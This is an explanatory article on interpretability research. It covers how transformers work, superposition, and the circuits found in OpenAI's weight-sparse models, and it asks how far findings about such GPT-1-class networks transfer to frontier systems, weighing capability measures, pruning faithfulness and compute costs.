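# Interpretability research on weak models: the capability gap to frontier systems and what findings carry across it

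## Research models, frontier systems and what it means to interpret a network

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. Frontier systems, the most capable AI models at a given time, are very large and expensive to run, and much of the work instead studies research models, which are networks that scientists train or choose for study. These are usually small and weak, and are often not the ones people use. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers published a study of language models in which they had forced almost all the internal connections to zero so that a person could trace the rest. The lead author put these models at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, at most. A year later, OpenAI's newest models were resolving open problems in mathematics. Whether a finding about a GPT-1-class network holds for such a system depends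 on details that take some vocabulary to follow.

### How a transformer works

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence, the transformer computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

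Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers. In GPT-1, introduced by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the list has 768 entries. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers read the results of earlier ones from the stream, so much interpretability work involves finding out what it contains at a given point.

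A model computes with two kinds of component, attention heads and neurons. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. For example, when a model is about to close a quotation, a head can retrieve from earlier in the text whether the opening mark was single or double. A neuron works at a single position. It computes a weighted sum of numbers from the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes the result back to the stream through another set of weights. GPT-1 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

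Training adjusts a network's parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Activations are the values that neurons and the residual stream take for one text, so they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Training starts from random weights. An automatic procedure feeds the network text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, so nobody writes a rule for closing quotations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

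### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover the mechanisms inside a neural network, ideally in a form as explicit as a sketch of a computer program. It is usually compared to reverse engineering, in which an engineer works out a machine's design from a finished specimen. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. One of their examples is a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which express quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

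Splitting a network into individual neurons, the obvious choice, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Its activation alone does not show which of the two the network has detected.

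A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. If each concept gets its own direction, a network can hold far more concepts than neurons. The concepts then interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference does little harm when each concept appears rarely. A toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe shows the effect with five concepts and two dimensions. The network compresses a list x of five values into two numbers, h = Wx, and then computes an approximation of the original list, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a table of weights, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which removes small amounts of interference.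 Superposition remains a hypothesis about real networks, and the same review lists other explanations. Each concept might have a separate direction that doesn't line up with the neurons, or random noise during training might spread one concept over several neurons.

If superposition is right, researchers need a way to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it must be able to rebuild the original activations. When this works well, the list has one entry for cats and another for cars, where the original network had a single neuron for both. Sharkey and colleagues caution that such methods still lack solid theoretical foundations.

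A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Researchers describe it as a set of nodes, which are single units such as neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights that join them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges in one of the OpenAI models. This circuit closes quoted text in a Python program with the correct quotation mark.

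Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part of the network to see what stops working. They often do this by holding a unit at its average value, so that it no longer carries any information about the current text. Suppose a neuron seems to detect quotation marks. If the model closes quotations just as well with that neuron held at its average, then either the model did not need it or some other part does the same job.

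Ablation also measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. The behaviour should persist when researchers freeze everything outside a proposed circuit, and break down when they freeze only the circuit. A plausible explanation still needs these checks. For example, someone might explain that a model closes a quotation by copying the most recent quotation mark. If the model actually counts the marks, that explanation is unfaithful, even on texts where copying and counting give the same answer.

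### From a few hundred parameters to the models of late 2026

The networks in this literature differ in size by a factor of a billion or more, and the jumps in ability between them matter at least as much.

| Network | Published parameters | Ability added |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest research networks | A few hundred | One narrow task, such as an operation on a short list of numbers |
| GPT-1 (2018) | About 117 million | Many language tasks from one pretrained network, after further training for each |
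| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Several tasks with no further training |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | New tasks learned from examples in the prompt |
| Leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Not published | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

GPT-1 was of little use after pretraining alone. For each task, Radford and colleagues added an output layer and trained the network again on labelled examples, after which it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-2 could perform several tasks without further training. GPT-3's developers typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that larger models gained more from such examples than smaller ones did.

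Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, give an idea of the capability gap between several of these models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so 90.2% is close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach, and companies have stopped reporting the score. The bottom of the range matters more for research models. GPT-2 scored not far above guessing, so MMLU measures almost nothing about weaker models, and researchers who want to compare them need a test that works at that level.

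### Prediction and performance

Pretraining loss is such a measure. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average error at doing so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Averaged over N tokens, this gives

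L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Some researchers quote the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L and which one can read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. GPT-1 had a perplexity of 18.4 on its collection of unpublished books, a loss of about 2.91.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that progress at prediction is the key to understanding the whole course of AI, and proposes that developers use it to compare their models. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which track a large change in ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where models began resolving open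 mathematical problems. In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small compared with the gain in ability.

These numbers can't show how far GPT-3.5 was ahead of GPT-1, because OpenAI measured them on private computer code and the GPT-1 figure comes from books. Even on identical text, loss per token may not be comparable, because two models may divide words into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better at prediction. Loss is a reliable way to compare models only when they share a test text and a way of dividing it into tokens.

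A deeper problem is that pretraining loss does not reflect any later training, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. After pretraining, frontier systems go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the losses of OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines performance on many tasks into one number. Faisal (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

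The two measures even show progress speeding up at different times. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that loss in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses task performance, finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, when loss was still falling slowly. Reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived around then.

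Measures of capability can also disagree about weak models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a model 1% the size of GPT-3 is better than people at predicting the next token. GPT-2, which is about that size, scored barely above chance on MMLU.

Gao and colleagues define capability as pretraining loss, which is reasonable for models that have only been pretrained. But a research model and an ordinary model with the same loss are equally good at predicting pretraining text, and may be equal at little else. The comparison does not measure whatever reinforcement learning adds to a frontier system.

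### Three questions for a finding from a weak model

A research model therefore differs from a frontier system in several ways, and three questions help separate these differences. The questions are a way to sort the evidence, not an established test in the field.

Researchers can study a behaviour in a weak model only if the model shows it. A network that cannot solve an open mathematical problem contains no mechanism for solving one. Weak and strong models both close quotations, so researchers can study that behaviour in either. They have to test for the behaviour directly rather than rely on loss, which averages over every token in the text, because a single skill can be present or missing without moving the average much.

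A stronger model may produce the same output as a weaker one by a different mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise an elephant by the texture of its hide, whereas people go by its shape. Two networks of different sizes could likewise use different mechanisms to produce something as simple as a quotation mark, and studying the smaller one alone cannot show whether they do.

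A method that works on a weak model may take too much labor or computing time to use on a stronger one. A researcher who spent one minute on each neuron of GPT-1 would need more than 600 hours, and GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters. Some methods also make the model less capable. The one that Gao and colleagues used requires training a new network from scratch, and they think networks made this way are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

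## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer and the circuits found in it

Gao and colleagues trained new networks because the connections in ordinary ones are hard to follow. In a dense model, where almost all weights are nonzero, each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (each entry in its list of numbers). A sparse autoencoder can split a dense model's activations into readable features, but each feature may still affect thousands of others. In the note *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao treats activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most others, as separate problems. Setting most weights to zero is crude, but it guarantees sparse connections because nothing passes through a weight of zero. Gao regards having to train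 a new model as a drawback worth accepting because the resulting circuits are clean.

### Training a network that is mostly zeros

The architecture is close to GPT-2's. Most experiments use 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and texts of at most 256 tokens. The training data is Python code generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Ten billion tokens use especially simple and repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. The researchers hoped the simple part would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but they did not test whether it did. All of the training data is narrower and more regular than general English.

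In each training step, an optimizer first adjusts the weights to improve the model's next prediction. The training program then sets the entries closest to zero in each weight matrix to zero, leaving every matrix with the same fraction of nonzero entries. The optimizer keeps computing updates for the zeroed entries, so a weight can return if its update is large enough. The matrices start out dense, and the permitted fraction of nonzero entries falls steadily over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that each neuron ends up with a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in a dense network.

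Activations are also made sparse, though less strictly than the weights. At fixed points in each layer, the network keeps the largest quarter of activations and sets the rest to zero. This improves the trade-off between capability and readable circuits up to a point, but stricter limits made it worse again. The network also includes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which records how often one follows the other. This table is deliberately kept dense so that the few nonzero weights elsewhere don't have to store these simple statistics.

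Because most weights are zero, total size and the number of nonzero weights can vary separately. The models had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero parameters, and the largest had about 1.9 billion parameters in all. With the total fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while holding the nonzero count fixed improved both, since the same number of connections was spread over more neurons. That is encouraging for larger models, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still lists this as unsolved, along with the high cost of training.

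### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it must tell a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or judge from a file's name whether the program is about to read the file or write to it.

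For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it alone. Each node is as small as the architecture allows: a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one residual channel. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes joined by two edges.

There are far too many subsets of nodes to try them all, so the researchers trained a mask while leaving the model's own weights alone. Each node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ and a switch s(τᵢ), which is 1 when τᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. In the pruned network the node's activation becomes

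x′ᵢ = s(τᵢ)·xᵢ + (1 − s(τᵢ))·mᵢ

where xᵢ is its normal activation and mᵢ is its average over the pretraining text. An optimizer adjusts the τ values to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node still switched on. Switches are awkward to optimise, because a small change in τᵢ usually changes nothing at all. The researchers get around this by computing the updates as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve.

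The last step finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The same mask must apply to every text in the task and every position in each text. Gao and colleagues consider this one of the method's advances, since some earlier techniques produce a separate circuit for each text.

A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its 20 circuits, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

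By this measure, circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio held across the task losses the researchers tried. If the pretraining losses had differed, the sparse model might have had smaller circuits simply because it was a worse model.

Part of the gap in circuit size between dense and sparse models comes from counting edges. Two dense components that can connect almost always do, so a dense circuit has more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple English stories, but counted nodes instead. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models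 did, and by a smaller margin. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies with the task.

Gao and colleagues also ran both ablation checks for faithfulness. The circuits were sufficient, because they still did the tasks with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, since performance collapsed when the researchers froze only the circuits, which means the network had no spare mechanism that could take over.

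### Closing a string

The researchers then chose three circuits and worked out by hand what each one computes. The simplest closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For example, the model has to continue `print("Circuit sparsity` with `")`, but if the string had opened with `('`, it would need `')`.

The circuit relies on an attention head. The head computes a key and a value at each position in the text, and also a query at the position where the model is about to make its prediction. It takes the product of the query with each key, and a calculation called softmax turns these products into each position's share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

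The computation runs as follows:

1. The opening token puts a signal into the residual stream, in one channel if it is `("` and in another if it is `('`.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes.
3. Both neurons write to two further channels. In the first of these, a "quote detector", either kind of quote produces a positive number. In the other, a "quote type classifier", a double quote produces a positive number and a single quote a negative one.
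4. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so most of its attention goes to the opening quote, and it copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the text.
5. A positive result raises the probability of `")`, and a negative one raises that of `')`.

The words inside the string hardly affect the head's output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text has 20 tokens and the product of query and key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at every other token. Softmax raises e to the power of each product, which gives about 403 for the quote and 1 for each of the other 19 tokens, so the quote gets 403/422 of the attention, or about 95%. If the classifier's value there is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head's output is about +0.95 or −0.95.

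The circuit has 9 edges. Two lead into the neurons, four lead from the neurons to the detector and the classifier, two lead into the attention head, and one carries the head's output back to the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account outside the task. Replacing the query with a true constant across all the pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it, so treating it as constant is a fair simplification. Across the same text, the channel that receives the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as an especially clean example, and other nodes in the circuit had less clear meanings. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later ran the model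 on a different collection of Python code and found that the two neurons responded to double and single quotes there too.

### Counting brackets by averaging

The next circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. In Python, `[5, 3, 11` needs one closing bracket, but a list that is the last item in another list needs two, so the model has to track how deeply the brackets are nested.

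The circuit begins with the token `[`, which leaves a signal in three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 sums these into one value, which is high at each opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to every position so far and outputs the average of their values. If b of the n tokens are opening brackets, this average is proportional to b/n. The head writes it to one residual channel, which the rest of the circuit uses as the nesting depth.

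A head in layer 4 turns this depth into a yes or no. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, an extra learned term in the softmax that takes up attention without passing on information. When the depth is low, the sink absorbs nearly all the attention and the head's output is close to zero. When the depth is high enough to outweigh the sink, the head writes a positive signal that makes `]]` the more likely continuation.

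An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on how much other text there is. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that the model closes two brackets whenever more than 15% of the tokens so far are opening brackets.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (correct) |
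| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

The long nested list has the same average as the short flat one, so later computations cannot distinguish them. With these numbers, the model would start to fail once the nested list reached 14 tokens.

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the unpruned model. On nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the depth signal shrank as the list grew, and the probability of `]]` fell with it until the wrong answer became more likely. They also put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

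The researchers used their explanation of the circuit to predict specific mistakes that the intact network makes on new kinds of text. This is better evidence for the circuit than ablation, which shows how a damaged network behaves on the task it was pruned for.

The explanation is still simplified. Its diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers removed redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Layer 3, for example, mostly amplifies the depth signal from layer 2. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a fixed multiple of the layer 2 signal, plus a constant, raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004. This supports calling the layer redundant, although the researchers warn that such rescaling can hide superposition when used freely.

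### Remembering the type of a variable

In the last of the three tasks, a program creates a variable `current` as either a set (`current = set()`) or an empty string (`current = ""`). Many lines later the variable appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The model retrieves the variable's type in two steps. At `set()` or `""`, an attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto that token. When `current` appears again later, a head in layer 6 attends to the token carrying the same name and copies the type from there to the end of the text. Attending to the earlier `current` would not be enough. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the residual stream at that earlier position has no information about the `set()` or `""` that follows.

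Gao and colleagues present this circuit as an example of a computation they can only partly interpret, because not all of its individual nodes have clear meanings. The string circuit comes from a different network, but the bracket circuit comes from the same one. OpenAI released this shared network publicly as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which lists about 0.4 billion parameters.

### How much of the network this explains

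The researchers picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's work. The other 17 tasks have pruned circuits and edge counts but no comparable explanation.

A more ambitious goal is to find circuits by reading the weights directly, without first choosing a task. This is practical only if the parts of a circuit have few connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues counted those connections.

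| Circuit | Edges joining its main parts to the network | Researchers' confidence in the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | "confident" |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | "believe" |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the simplified account | "reasonably confident" |

The researchers thought someone could trace the string circuit without knowing the task, but expected this to be hard for the other two circuits. Bracket counting is a very simple skill, yet a full account of it would have to cover 1,500 edges.

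Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim started from individual weights and asked how many have a short description. They removed one weight at a time from the neuron layers and found where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote small Python functions to predict where the weight would matter. A function passed if restoring the weight only at the predicted places recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. It had to meet both thresholds reliably on ten samples of fresh text.

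About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed. For the fairest comparison, Drori trained a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, and the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no verified description. The true share may be higher, because the functions could use only a few neighbouring tokens. For one weight connected with string closing, the best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. Even a good description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

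Some nodes also remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept may be spread over several nodes that have other functions too. A node's meaning can depend on how active it is. The depth channel in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so an explanation has to account for both whether the channel is active and how strongly.

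### Whether pruning finds the real mechanism

Most of the numerical results rely on mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires that swapping two activations of a node not affect performance if they have the same meaning under the proposed explanation. It also requires that the circuit still work when a node considered irrelevant takes any value it has on ordinary text, whereas mean ablation tests only the node's average value. The OpenAI circuits do not fully meet either requirement, and early experiments suggested that even the second alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

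The researchers preferred mean ablation to activation patching, a common method that swaps a node's activation between two paired texts. Their reason was that both texts in a pair use the same variable name in the general version of the variable task, so swapping would not change the nodes that copy the name and would wrongly leave them out of the circuit. The researchers also argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look simpler than they are, because pushing a network into an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than help it.

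In one experiment, Drori used the pruning method to search for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, an optimizer can apparently build a new mechanism from parts that did something else in the original network. Drori also found that individual nodes sometimes changed their meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

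Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the opposite-gender rule, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of those sentences wrong.

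One cause is a step near the end of the network that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the stream contains, and the rescaling amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have an effect that originally took many. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

These experiments do not apply directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average value might have been more faithful. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in the intact model, and that evidence does not depend on pruning. The experiments cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure, which is an average over 20 circuits found by the automatic method, most of which nobody has checked by hand. Drori suggests repeating that comparison with a pruning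 method that also rewards faithfulness, and attributes the problems found so far to the pruning rather than to sparse training.

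## What the comparison with GPT-1 shows

Leo Gao told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that the sparse model was at most as capable as GPT-1. The article, published on 13 November 2025, says that Gao and his colleagues had not compared the two directly. His remark is therefore an informal upper bound from someone who knows the models well, and it does not indicate how far below GPT-1 they might be.

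### Two models with little in common

GPT-1's training text was prose from more than 7,000 unpublished books in various genres, according to *GPT* (2018), a set of notes on the original paper. OpenAI trained it for a month on 8 GPUs. The sparse models learned only from Python code, and most of them had a much smaller vocabulary than GPT-1 and half its context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

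| | GPT-1 | OpenAI's sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Unpublished books | Python code generated by two larger models |
| Vocabulary | About 40,000 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Context | 512 tokens | 256 tokens in most experiments |
| Layers | 12 | 8 in most experiments |
| Total parameters | About 117 million | 118 million and 475 million in the two networks with hand-explained circuits |

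The network that contains the string-closing circuit has fewer nonzero parameters than GPT-1, although their total counts are almost identical. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, gives the network's total as 118 million, but this includes all the zeros, which have no effect on the output. Nearly every weight in GPT-1 is nonzero.

The two models also learned different skills. After further training, GPT-1 could answer questions in English and judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. The sparse model saw only Python, so it had little chance to learn either skill except from comments and quoted text. GPT-1 was trained on novels, which would have taught it little Python. "At most as capable" is therefore better read as a judgment about the models' general level, since the sparse model's skills can't be a subset of GPT-1's.

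### What a fair test would need

Comparing pretraining losses wouldn't reliably check the remark, because the sparse model and GPT-1 have different vocabularies and were trained on different kinds of text. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 2,048, or about 7.6, with the sparse model's vocabulary and about 10.6 with GPT-1's. The texts also differ in difficulty. Python's grammar often leaves only one or two sensible continuations, which is rare in a novel.

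Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens removes the first problem:

loss per character = (number of tokens × loss per token) / number of characters

Suppose two models read the same 1,000-character program (the numbers are invented). The first splits it into 400 tokens and has a loss of 1.5 per token, for a total of 600, or 0.60 per character. The second splits it into 250 longer tokens and has a loss of 2.2 per token, for a total of 550, or 0.55 per character. The second model predicts the program better, although its loss per token is much higher.

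The two models also differ in training data. GPT-1 was trained on books and the sparse model on Python code, so each would be at a disadvantage on the other's kind of text. A cleaner test would be to train a dense network of GPT-1's shape on the same Python code, with the same vocabulary and context, and see whether the sparse model could match its loss. OpenAI's release already includes three dense models of different widths trained on this data, so such a network would be a natural addition. This test would cover only Python prediction. Comparing the sparse model with GPT-1 itself would require training a sparse model on books and then giving it the same 12 language tasks.

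### What zeros cost and what width buys back

Gao and colleagues compared their own models by plotting each one's pretraining loss against the size of its circuits, which they could do because loss is comparable across most of them. The best combinations form a frontier, along which a model can reach lower loss only with larger circuits. Setting more weights to zero moves a model along this frontier, while widening the model at a fixed number of nonzero weights shifts the frontier itself.

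Gao and colleagues explain that widening helps, even though it adds only zeros, because a wider network has more places to put its nonzero weights, and the choice of places carries information. Specifying the positions of 10 million nonzero weights takes about 47 million bits if there are 100 million possible positions, and about 81 million bits if there are a billion. With the number of layers fixed, a network with ten times as many positions is about 3.2 times as wide, so each neuron has about a third as many connections for a researcher to follow.

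However, increasing width has not been enough to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-1's parameter count is about eight times the largest nonzero-weight count in the main comparison, and GPT-3's is nearly 12,000 times as large. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, since a sparse model might need fewer nonzero weights than a dense one to reach the same loss, but a modest saving would still leave a very large gap to GPT-3.

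Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This matters for building more capable models, because adding training text is a common way to make them.

The frontier also depends on what counts as interpretable. In another experiment, the researchers replaced each node's range of activations with two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. A node that needs only two values is easier to explain, because one only has to say when it is on. The results were noisy, but with total size fixed, circuits from models with more nonzero weights tended to work better after the replacement, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. A model with very few connections may encode more information in the strength of each signal, as the bracket-counting circuit does when it represents nesting depth. Widening the model tended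 to help on both measures.

### Why a network of zeros is expensive to run

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to use. Multiplying by zero still takes computation on current chips.

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, and the Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, has units called tensor cores built for this. They load a matrix in rectangular blocks and multiply whole blocks at once. Together they can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's general-purpose cores. A large block might measure 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 of those entries are nonzero, but the tensor cores still process all of them.

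The general-purpose cores can skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower. In principle they would be faster overall once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that the actual threshold was below 1%, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is also slow. Nvidia's chips also have a mode for sparse matrices, but it requires at least two zeros in every group of four entries and at best doubles the speed, even when 999 out of 1,000 entries are zero.

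Training also takes computation and memory that faster multiplication would not save. It has to compute updates for the zero weights too, since any of them can become nonzero again, and that step multiplies two dense matrices. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Early attempts to store fewer of these averages made training noticeably worse. The researchers wrote some faster code for sparse matrices but could not use it during training without rebuilding much of their software, and they chose to run more experiments instead.

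Different hardware might narrow the gap. Cerebras' *Train a model with weight sparsity* presents sparsity as a way to save computing and memory on hardware that can take advantage of irregular zeros. Cerebras makes AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Gao and colleagues expect dense networks to keep an advantage on any chip, because routing each weight separately takes extra wiring, which uses space that a dense design could fill with arithmetic units. They think the remaining engineering problems are tractable but consider a drastic increase in scale unlikely without more work on them.

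### The price of an interpretable GPT-3

Gao and colleagues mainly hope to train a moderate-sized model that people can understand completely, and they give GPT-3 as an example of the level they mean. A rough estimate of the compute needed starts from GPT-3's own training, which Cerebras puts at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 15 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's older V100 chips. Multiplying by 100 and by 1,000 gives the following range.

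| Model | Operations | Time on 10,000 V100s | Time on 100,000 H100s at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 15 days | 53 minutes |
| Sparse equivalent, 100 times the cost | 3.14 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | 4 days |
| Sparse equivalent, 1,000 times the cost | 3.14 × 10²⁶ | 41 years | 37 days |

Real training runs take much longer than the times in the last column, because chips never sustain their full rated speed. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By that estimate, an interpretable version of a model from 2020 would take between 1.5 and 15 times as many operations to train as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. That would be very expensive for a model nobody would want to use as a product, but a large AI company could probably afford it.

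All of this assumes that the ratio of 100 to 1,000 stays the same at GPT-3's scale, and Gao and colleagues measured no model near that size. Better software and training methods could lower the ratio. It could also rise if a larger model needed a much higher proportion of zeros to keep its circuits readable. The difficulty of keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is a more serious obstacle, because paying for the computation would not by itself solve it.

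The sum also excludes the work of interpretation. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to find good settings, and a person then needed about a day to explain even a simple circuit. GPT-3 can do far more than 20 tasks. The researchers expect that explaining complex behaviour in capable models will require automation because the circuits would be extremely large.

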